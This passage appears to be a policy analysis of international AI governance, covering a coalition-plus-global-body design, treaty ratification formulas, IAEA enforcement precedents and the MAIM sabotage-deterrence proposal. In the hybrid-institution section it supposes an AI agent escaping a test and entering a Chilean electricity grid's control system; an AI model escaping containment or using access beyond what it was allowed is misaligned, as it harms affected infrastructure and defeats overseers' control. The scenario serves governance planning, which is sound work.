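A hybrid architecture gives separate tasks to a coalition and a global body and formally links them. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper based on 714 international policy documents, argues that governments can make progress in specific domains without first agreeing on broad principles. That fits the evidence on AI, since the United States rejects global governance but has agreed to an incident channel with China. The division below assigns tasks according to who has the necessary access and who has to believe the result.

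| Task | Lead | Why | What the other part does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Coalition | Few countries have the experts or the companies' cooperation | The global body trains evaluators elsewhere |
| Incident alerts | Coalition | A warning has to arrive within hours | Any state can send in a report and receive warnings that concern it |
| Inspections | Coalition | Hosts will admit only inspectors whom they trust with secrets | The global body receives the conclusions, without the secrets |
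| Scientific assessment | Global body | Rivals will dismiss findings from the other side's experts | The coalition supplies test results and incident data |
| Standards for everyone | Global body | States left out of a decision are likely to resist it | The coalition writes the first version and tries it out |
| Access for poorer countries | Global body | Donors choosing the recipients would look like patronage | The coalition provides most of the money and computing time |

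Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted more than 100 institutions dealing with AI. When institutions overlap, one forum can continue working if another is blocked, and governments can compare different approaches. But governments and companies can also forum shop, taking a question to whichever body is likely to decide in their favor. For example, a developer that failed a demanding test in one country might obtain a certificate in another and present it as equivalent.

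Since nobody has the authority to abolish the other bodies, a more modest remedy would be for coalition members to accept a certificate from elsewhere only if their own institutes could repeat a sample of the tests and get the same result. This rule would apply equally to certificates from a future WAICO programme and from an American company's auditor. The founding text should also give one body final authority over each task, because if two bodies declared different capability thresholds, companies would choose the higher.

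A coalition and a global body together might still leave some matters uncovered, such as military AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limits both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian AI, and WAICO has the same limit. For now, only the United States and China have a high-level channel that might deal with frontier AI in each other's armed forces, and their one reported understanding on the subject is unwritten. If a hybrid excludes military AI, its members should say so openly, because a company could move a dangerous training run into a defence contract.

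### The links between them

Open accession is the first safeguard against the coalition shutting out other states. The treaty should list what a state must do to join, such as passing a law on incident reports and accepting inspections of its large data centres. A state that meets these conditions should become a member unless two thirds of the existing members vote against it. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule, a single member can keep out a rival for reasons that may have little to do with safety. The conditions also have to apply to friendly states, or the coalition will repeat the mistake the group made in 2008, when it exempted India from its safeguards requirement.

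States without frontier developers need an easier way to join the coalition, since a country with no large data centres has nothing to inspect. Such a state could join by sharing incident reports and agreeing not to host unapproved training runs. This would be a small burden for the state, and the agreement on training runs would help the coalition if a company tried to move to a country with no rules.

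The coalition should also have to report to states outside it. Once a year it could send the General Assembly its test methods, the number of inspections and incidents, and any cases in which a member refused access. It would leave out model weights, unpatched security flaws, and the names of informants. A yearly report is too slow for emergencies, so when the coalition learns that an AI agent has entered a country's systems, it should warn that country directly within 24 hours.

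Coalition standards could be extended to all states in stages. Members would first use a standard among themselves for a year and publish the results. The Scientific Panel would report whether the standard's tests measured what they were meant to. The Global Dialogue would then discuss the standard, and the General Assembly could recommend it to all states. If a later treaty made it binding, governments outside the coalition would have a vote on the final version.

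Critics could fairly object that this would only let outsiders approve what others had already settled. Once companies have built their testing around a standard, nobody will want to change it much. To give other countries influence earlier, the Assembly could elect eight states from outside the coalition to the committee that writes the first draft, with two from Africa, two from Latin America and four from other regions. These states should have full votes on standards but none on inspections, because they would not be admitting inspectors themselves. The coalition should pay for their experts so that poorer countries can afford to take part.

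### A hybrid for the proposed institution

The institution in the Call could combine these pieces without every government having to join the same organisation. It would have a core, a coalition and a global side.

The core is the channel between the United States and China. It should stay separate, because neither country would use it freely if every message went to an international staff. At first, the only link would be a promise by both governments to pass on warnings to any third country in danger. If they later agree on limits and mutual inspections, the coalition's technical staff could provide equipment or check results at their request.

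The coalition would begin with the Call's signatories and any other willing states. A short treaty would oblige them to report serious incidents, require outside tests of frontier models, declare large data centres and let inspectors visit. A small secretariat would run the alert system, and the safety institutes would do the testing under contract. Once the tests were reliable enough, members could add a market rule. It could start with products sold to governments, so that a mistake would not disrupt the whole economy.

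**The global side** would use the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and a new fund under the General Assembly to pay for training and computing time. The fund's board should have equal numbers of contributing and receiving countries. China already offers training, so WAICO could help deliver it. That would give contributors one less reason to set up a competing programme.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes a test and enters the control system of an electricity grid in Chile, which has signed neither the Call nor the WAICO agreement. The hybrid might work like this:

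1. The Chilean operator notices the intrusion and its government reports it to the coalition's alert desk.
2. The desk warns every country with similar equipment and asks the safety institutes whether they recognise the agent's behaviour.
3. An institute traces it to the company, and the desk contacts the American government, which is not obliged to answer unless it has joined the treaty.
4. If the intrusion also affects Chinese-owned equipment, Washington uses the core channel to tell Beijing that it was not an attack.
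5. The company's government gives Chile the technical records, or the coalition publishes its refusal to do so.
6. The Scientific Panel includes the case in its next assessment and notes any similar incidents elsewhere.

Chile would gain an early warning, expert help and a public record without requiring the United States to accept a global regulator. It would still have no right to inspect the company, because only an American commitment could provide that. Middle powers therefore need to keep asking for that access while they build what is already possible.

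WAICO's Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC. The new institution should ask for that status and offer WAICO the same. Kenya would be well placed to act as a go-between, because it signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement and belongs to the safety institutes' network. At first the two organisations would need to agree only on a common form for incident reports, which a government could fill in once and send to both.

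## Bringing rules into force and keeping them current

A treaty for the coalition would bind nobody until enough governments had ratified it, and AI would keep changing in the meantime. The table shows how long earlier agreements took to get from the first serious talks to entry into force.

| Agreement | Serious talks began | Opened for signature | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
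| Partial nuclear test ban | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | About 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1982, for the framework convention | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Early 1980s | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 15 years |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Nearly 33 years so far |
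| Landmine treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 2 years and 5 months |

The landmine treaty was the quickest, at 29 months. If the computing work needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it will fall to about a fourteenth in that time. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations chosen on the first day of negotiations would then, when the treaty took effect, allow a model that would originally have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁷. If the treaty took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the limit would be about 150 times too high.

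Progress may slow, but treaty-making could keep up only if it slowed a great deal. The UN's quickest response to an AI incident in 2026 was the Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which came two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident and was not binding. Negotiators can still save years by choosing a formula that brings a treaty into force sooner and by letting members update the rules afterwards.

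### How the test ban came to depend on 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. By the summer of 2025, 178 states had ratified, including 35 of the 44, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, the Arms Control Association notes.

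Even without these disputes, the formula was risky. If each of the 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about one in ten.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) explains how negotiators ended up with such a list. Most wanted to require a simple number of ratifications, such as the 30 suggested by Japan or the 60 suggested by Australia. China, Russia and Britain insisted on binding the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Naming only those eight would have been awkward, because Arab states refused to do anything that might legitimise Israel's nuclear weapons. The chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, therefore listed the members taking part in the Geneva negotiations that had a nuclear power or research reactor, a neutral test that captured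 all eight.

India had already said it would not join without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that anyone who insisted on having India on the list did not want the treaty to enter into force. British officials apparently expected a strict formula to win over Pakistan and leave India too isolated to refuse. Instead, Pakistan would not sign without India, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

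Johnson, who reported on the talks for campaign groups and strongly supports the treaty, blames the negotiators for neglecting the formula until the last few months. In June 1996 Ramaker proposed that if the named states had not all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough to bring the treaty into force, but any of those 75 states could first call for a two-thirds vote. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal, and a deadline left no time to improve it. A former American official later recalled a private Russian message suggesting that Moscow would have settled for a treaty among the five nuclear powers. If he was right, one of the demands that produced the list was negotiable.

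### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

In November 1996, eight weeks after the test ban treaty opened for signature, the states that had signed it set up a Preparatory Commission to build its monitoring system, without waiting for the treaty to take effect. They had a legal reason to start early, because the treaty requires verification to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force.

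The system monitors the ground, the sea and the air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. By June 2025 the commission had installed 301 of 321 planned stations. It had 340 staff and a budget of $139 million that year, and had received about $3.1 billion since 1997. The United States helps with software and equipment, although it has not ratified the treaty.

When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, the treaty's monitoring network was about 60 per cent complete. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, and member governments received a first automatic analysis within two hours. The yield was under a kiloton, smaller than the network was designed to detect. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that probably came from the test. The network can now detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT,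 according to APLN (2026). The same source counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty does not account for all of that decline, because Russia and the United States had stopped testing several years before it opened for signature.

On-site inspection is still missing because members can demand it only once the test ban treaty is in force. Until then, inspectors can only hold rehearsals, such as the field exercise planned for Namibia in 2026, which Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes. The norm against testing is also less secure than a binding rule would be. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's Izumi Nakamitsu warned in August 2026 that one country's return to testing could lead others to follow.

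An AI treaty could set up a preparatory commission like the one for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Member states could then fund a chip register, an incident desk and inspector training from the day they sign. But few checks on AI training could work without the cooperation of the country being checked, whereas a seismic station in Norway can detect an explosion in Russia without Russia's help.

### Numbers, shares and provisional application

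| Formula | Example | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Named states | Test ban: 44 states | Any one of them |
| A number of states | Chemical weapons: 65; landmines: 40 | Nobody alone |
| A share of the activity | Montreal Protocol: 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | States with a large share |
| Provisional application | World trade rules from 1948 until the WTO replaced them | Nobody, among the states that agree to it |

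A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, from any countries, puts pressure on those that hesitate. In 1997 the Clinton administration told senators that if the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect without the United States, Americans would miss out on posts and decisions in the new organisation. The Senate consented a few days before the convention took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three named powers and 40 other countries. China and France joined only in 1992, so requiring all five nuclear powers to ratify could have delayed the treaty by 22 years.

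The drawback is that a treaty can take effect without the countries it mainly concerns. Requiring ratification by countries that account for a set share of the regulated activity avoids this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so when it refused, nearly all the other industrialised countries had to join for the treaty to take effect. Russia, with 17 per cent, used this leverage to gain European support for its entry into the WTO, and ratified in late 2004.

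Suppose the United States has 60 per cent of the world's AI training compute, China 20 per cent and all other countries 20 per cent. Any threshold above 40 per cent would let the United States block the treaty from taking effect, and one above 80 per cent would let China block it too. The percentage therefore determines which countries must join. Negotiators would also need to agree on how much compute each country had in a base year, which nobody can yet measure precisely.

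Under provisional application, states follow a treaty before it formally enters into force. Austria proposed this for the test ban, and Johnson later drafted a text that would cover every ratifying state unless it opted out. American negotiators objected that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation or compel an inspection. Provisional application can also bind a government more than its legislature expected. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered Russia to pay shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, because the treaty had applied provisionally.

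An AI treaty can set different conditions for bringing each duty into force. Incident reports are useful even if few countries send them, so the duty to report could apply provisionally from signature and take full effect after ten ratifications. A limit on training should wait until both the United States and China have ratified. Ramaker's fallback would suit the duties in between, such as outside tests of models, though a two-year wait would be better than five.

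### Changing the rules after ratification

Many treaties put technical details in an annex that members can change without ratifying a new text. The James Martin Center's briefing book, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), reproduces the procedure in the test ban:

1. A member proposes a technical or administrative change, and the organisation's head evaluates it within 60 days.
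2. The Executive Council, made up of governments, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If someone objects, all the members decide at their next conference, by two thirds of those voting if they cannot reach consensus.
5. The change normally binds everyone 180 days after the members receive formal notice.

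An ordinary amendment to the test ban treaty fails if a single member votes against it. The procedure for technical changes is much easier, but it can still take about 14 months even if no one objects. By then, an AI threshold would be about three and a half times too high, so an AI treaty would need shorter deadlines. Members cannot use either procedure until the test ban treaty is in force, so they cannot remove the list of 44 states that keeps it from taking effect.

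The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for updating its lists of chemicals. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on the lists. Members agreed to add such agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The slow update did little harm because the treaty's general ban on chemical weapons already covered the attack.

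Shipping has a tougher version, in which changes to the main treaty on safety at sea take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of members or from members with half the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports within 15 months, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

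Members can also let a smaller body change a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission may change that number, but the European Parliament or the member governments can reject the change within a set period. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the nearest equivalent in a global treaty.

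Review clauses are too slow on their own. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets its first review ten years after it enters into force, although a majority of members can call a special session within 30 days. An AI treaty could require a review whenever a model reaches an agreed level of ability, even if members had just met.

Expiry dates force governments to review a rule, but the rule lapses if they cannot agree on a replacement, as happened with New START. A better default for AI might be a threshold that falls by two thirds every year unless members vote to stop it. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. This would keep pace with improvements in training methods if current estimates of their speed are right. If those estimates are too high, the threshold would gradually cover universities and small companies whose models are not dangerous,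 so members would need an easy way to pause the reductions.

### The objection from national consent

Delegation lets officials change a country's duties without a new vote in its legislature. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members as American law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body.

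The usual reply is that the legislature agreed to the procedure when it ratified the treaty. This is convincing if the power is narrow enough for legislators to foresee its uses, but much weaker if the treaty lets an expert committee redefine "dangerous AI" as it likes. A government's silence is also poor evidence of consent if nobody in the government can judge a technical proposal in 90 days.

Experts know better than legislators how much compute now produces a given ability, but they have no special right to decide how much risk a country should accept. The treaty could therefore specify the ability that worries governments and let a technical body adjust the threshold, the number of operations used as a proxy for that ability. If the threshold had fallen tenfold since the last ratification, members would have to ratify again before it fell further. Each proposed change should go to national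 legislatures on the same day it goes to governments, with a right to opt out. These steps would slow changes, but a threshold would do little if a large member's courts refused to enforce it.

### The Chatham House plan for a crisis

All these procedures assume that governments want a treaty in the first place. Chatham House doubts that they will before a crisis. Its March paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), therefore proposes a "second-best" approach, which is to prepare for one in four main ways:

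1. Diplomats draft treaty texts now, with the scope and main duties settled and separate modules for different kinds of crisis. They leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later.
2. Governments agree on red lines, meaning risks they will not accept, such as AI that helps design biological weapons. Crossing one activates procedures such as threat reporting.
3. AI safety institutes gain formal crisis powers and money, and form teams that can work across borders.
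4. National laws define triggers in advance. When one occurs, a government can demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system, under the supervision of courts.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want companies to design their systems so that they can be shut down. The table compares five earlier shocks, most of which the paper discusses.

| Shock | International result | Time | What existed beforehand |
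|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency | 13 months | The OECD, which housed the agency |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months to signature | The IAEA and its draft guidelines |
| Financial crash, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 7 months | A weaker forum with a similar task |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | No new institution | None | No body with authority over it |
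| Covid-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, with weak duties | More than 5 years | The World Health Organization, without enforcement powers |

Chernobyl is the best evidence for drafting rules early. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help in 1984 and 1985, when few governments were interested in making them binding. After the disaster, negotiators turned the guidelines into two treaties within months, and the one requiring countries to warn their neighbours of an accident took effect in October 1986. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports rather than on international inspectors.

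Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut a group of greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years. No sudden disaster led to the amendment's adoption, so it is better evidence that a draft can be adopted after years of waiting than that a crisis will get one passed.

The oil importers that founded the International Energy Agency provisionally applied its founding agreement as soon as sixteen governments signed it in November 1974, although it formally entered into force only in January 1976. Under the agreement, if members lost 7 per cent of their oil supply, they would share what remained unless enough of them voted against it. This trigger did not work in the 1979 crisis after the Iranian revolution, because the price of oil more than doubled but the shortage stayed below 7 per cent. Members have never used the full sharing system, but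 they have released stocks by agreement, as in 1991 and 2022. An AI institution should therefore require members to act when a trigger is reached, but also let them act before then.

The oil importers could also act without the exporters, since they controlled their own stocks and consumption. Few countries have a similar advantage with frontier AI.

The case for giving institutes crisis powers is more mixed. WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and badly disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new cybersecurity centre coordinated the response with private companies because people trusted its expertise, but an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain reformed its own crisis planning afterwards, while little changed internationally. UN experts had agreed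 in 2015 that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, yet investigators later linked WannaCry to North Korea, so a red line may not deter much without an agreed response to violations.

Covid-19 is the most worrying comparison for engineered pathogens. It caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments competed for vaccines and argued over where the virus came from. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a shock is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers similarly, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and an existing institution. These conditions are plausible, but the evidence is a handful of cases the researchers chose themselves.

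By those standards, an accident at one American or Chinese laboratory would be a poor basis for a treaty, because other governments would blame the host and the host would probably dispute the facts. A failure that hit banks or power grids in both countries would be a better basis. Governments also need to know whom to contact in other countries. IPS Journal points out that bank supervisors work well together because they have similar jobs, while few countries have an AI ministry and those that exist cannot investigate or punish companies.

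### Rules written in a hurry

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council required every state to freeze terrorists' assets and make supporting terrorism a serious crime. The Council did not define terrorism, and some governments used the new laws against peaceful opponents. The rules made after the 2008 financial crash were more careful but still one-sided. Wilkinson and colleagues note that rich countries' regulators largely wrote them, and that poorer countries had little influence despite suffering from the crash.

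Drafting in advance reduces the first danger, but it can make the second worse. Diplomats and companies with time could prepare a text that suits them, then present it when nobody has time to object. For instance, a large AI developer might favour emergency licences that its smaller rivals could not afford. The drafts should therefore be public, and governments outside the coalition should help write them. The Global Dialogue's meeting in May 2027 would be a reasonable place to start, since Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using the Dialogue for informal talks of this kind.

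Governments also need to agree on limits to emergency powers before an emergency occurs. An order restricting an AI system could lapse after 90 days unless members confirmed it by a two-thirds vote. The institute that requested the order would have to publish its evidence, except for details that would help an attacker. Institutes from at least two countries, including one that hosts no frontier developer, should have to agree that a trigger had occurred. This would make it harder for one government to use a false alarm against a foreign competitor. It might also delay the response to a real emergency by several hours, so each government should keep the power to isolate an AI system on its own territory immediately.

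## Answering violations

Limits on AI training and orders to restrict a system will do little if a member can ignore them without consequence. The Call for Control does not mention penalties. A treaty would have to specify who determines that a state has violated it, who is notified, how long the accused state has to correct the problem, and who decides what happens next. The IAEA has used a procedure like this for more than 30 years, with mixed results.

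### From an inspector's report to a penalty

The IAEA's Statute sets out these steps:

1. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The board has 35 member governments and decides most matters by simple majority.
2. If the board agrees that there is a violation, it calls on the state to correct it at once.
3. The board reports the violation to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
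4. If the state has not fully corrected the problem "within a reasonable time", the board can cut off technical assistance and ask for equipment and materials back.
5. On the board's recommendation, two thirds of the members voting can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

Anything stronger, such as sanctions that bind every country, needs a Security Council decision. No state can veto the earlier steps. But the Statute doesn't define a "reasonable time" or say how soon the board must report to the Council.

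In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) counts six states that the IAEA had reported for non-compliance by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He is surprised that members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. A vague term lets the board allow for unusual circumstances, but also makes it easier to treat similar cases differently.

The IAEA's standard of proof is more useful to copy. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, so the agency's board can act if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The board still has to weigh all the facts and investigate any reasonable explanation. An AI institution needs the same rule, or a company could avoid a finding against it by deleting its records.

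### North Korea's freeze and withdrawal

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration in May 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea refused access to two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the Director General demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused again and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

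The Council responded on 11 May by calling on North Korea to comply, but imposed no penalty. China opposed sanctions. A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence inspectors needed. The IAEA's board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid on 10 June 1994, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

A bargain achieved more. Former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that month, and in October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for two modern reactors and fuel oil. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The deal collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. The fuel deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors.

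North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council again on 12 February. PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003) quotes the agency's head as saying that North Korea had "backed the agency into a corner". International Peace Institute (2010) records that the Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and again after a second test in 2009. Even the first sanctions came too late to prevent North Korea from building a bomb.

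Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. The National reports that Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. If that is right, a permanent member of the Security Council has bought weapons from a state it was supposed to help restrain.

### Iran's two referrals

The path worked better with Iran the first time. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002. The United States wanted the board to report Iran to the Council in November 2003, but the board only censured Iran, according to PBS NewsHour (2003). The board held back because Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran resumed enrichment, the board reported it in February 2006, and the Council began imposing sanctions that December.

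Iran did not comply with most of the Security Council's demands between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). American and European restrictions on its oil sales and banks then increased the pressure. The sanctions were most useful as something to trade away in the 2015 nuclear deal. But the United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. Other states could conclude that complying might not earn them the promised reward.

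The second referral took longer and has achieved less. On 12 June 2025, in the IAEA resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board found that Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites was non-compliance, but put off deciding when to tell the Council. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel had prepared for months, so the finding probably did not cause the attack. But governments may now worry that a vote meant to bring inspectors back could help justify a war.

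Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. When the board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the board noted that Iran had corrected nothing in 12 months (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), but still did not report Iran. The board reported Iran on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

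The Arms Control Association considered Council action unlikely because Russia and China had voted against the referral and called it legally baseless (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, IAEA head Rafael Grossi again asked Iran for access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By 19 November inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites, and their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

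Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade, possibly enough for ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where it is. Iran's ambassador called safe access "materially impossible" while the country was at war, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. That is a fair reason to postpone a visit during air strikes, but not to withhold a written account of the material.

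| Case | Finding | Report to the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, first | April 1993 | Same day | Stalled at the Council; a deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants in 1994 |
| North Korea, second | February 2003 | Same day | Stalled at the Council until the 2006 bomb test |
| Iran, first | September 2005 | February 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006, which helped produce the 2015 deal |
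| Iran, second | June 2025 | September 2026 | Stalled at the board for 15 months, then at the Council |

One remedy is to settle the response before anyone knows which state it will affect. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* describes general resolutions the Council could pass, requiring any state that fails to correct a violation to suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. A permanent member would then find it harder to protect a friendly state, though all five would first have to accept the rule. The members of an AI treaty could write such consequences into the treaty itself.

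### Six ways to put pressure on a violator

| Instrument | Who can use it | Past result | Weakness against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Inspectors, or anyone with evidence | Helped end illegal production of an ozone-depleting gas in China | Leaders can ignore it |
| Loss of benefits | The institution | North Korea left the IAEA three days after losing aid | They supply most of the benefits |
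| Trade limits on non-members | Members acting together | Encouraged states to join the Montreal Protocol | Members need their products |
| Chip export controls | The United States and a few other producers | Made advanced computing scarcer and dearer in China | Washington controls most of them, and already uses them against China |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council | Helped bring about the 2015 Iran deal | Each can veto them |
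| Sabotage or force | Any government with the means | Badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 | Retaliation, possibly nuclear |

Publicity can work even against a great power. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, though nobody had imposed a penalty, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. It helped that the culprits were small factories whose work the government had no strategic reason to protect. A government would have such a reason to protect a secret national AI project.

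The Montreal Protocol also has the best-known trade measure. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect, and later to stop exporting to them. The ban then extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the same rules. The measure therefore penalised countries for their conduct rather than for staying outside the treaty, which made it easier to defend as fair. Members rarely needed the measure because nearly every country joined.

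The market club described earlier could make the same exception for a country that stays outside but accepts equivalent checks on its frontier training. The club's limits would work best on countries with a few ambitious companies and large exports.

Chip controls act more directly on the ability to train a model, but the United States has used them since 2022 to slow China's progress whether or not China breaks an agreement. A penalty only encourages compliance if the target can escape it by complying. Washington could instead offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, which would give China something to lose by breaking the agreement. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the two governments suspended several of their new restrictions within weeks.

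### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harsher restraint called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. A country that built superintelligence and kept control of it might dominate all the others. If it lost control, everyone could die. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project in either case.

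"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its project. They could begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for example by paying an insider to corrupt a training run. They could then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and use missiles as a last resort. The paper argues that no government would try for dominance, since each would expect this response. It also argues that states already have the means to make such threats, so the task is to keep the situation stable.

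The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a serious weakness. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, when it usually knows that the attack has happened. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a forecast of what an AI system will be able to do.

Detection is the hardest problem. A determined state may already be able to hide a large data centre, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which would leave no trace outside the building. The proposal relies on espionage to detect such violations. Leading AI projects employ many people and use networks that skilled hackers can enter, so a rival may learn a lot about them without inspections. That is plausible for today's companies, but less so for a small military team that expects to be spied on.

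Escalation is another worry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and security could eventually make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a likely situation, not calling for attacks, and that careful management can prevent escalation. They suggest that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the casualties of a strike, but an attack on American or Chinese soil could still start a war between nuclear powers.

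A government could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is secretly making such a bid, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of innocent ones. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is only about 30 per cent. The proposal would reduce this risk by distinguishing dangerous projects from acceptable ones in advance and using inspections to reassure rivals. MAIM would therefore depend on verification, even though it might seem to replace it.

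Using force against a violator might delay a training run, but it could leave other governments knowing less about what the violator still has. The 2025 strikes on Iran wrecked its three known enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. Model weights are much easier to move than uranium, and they can be copied.

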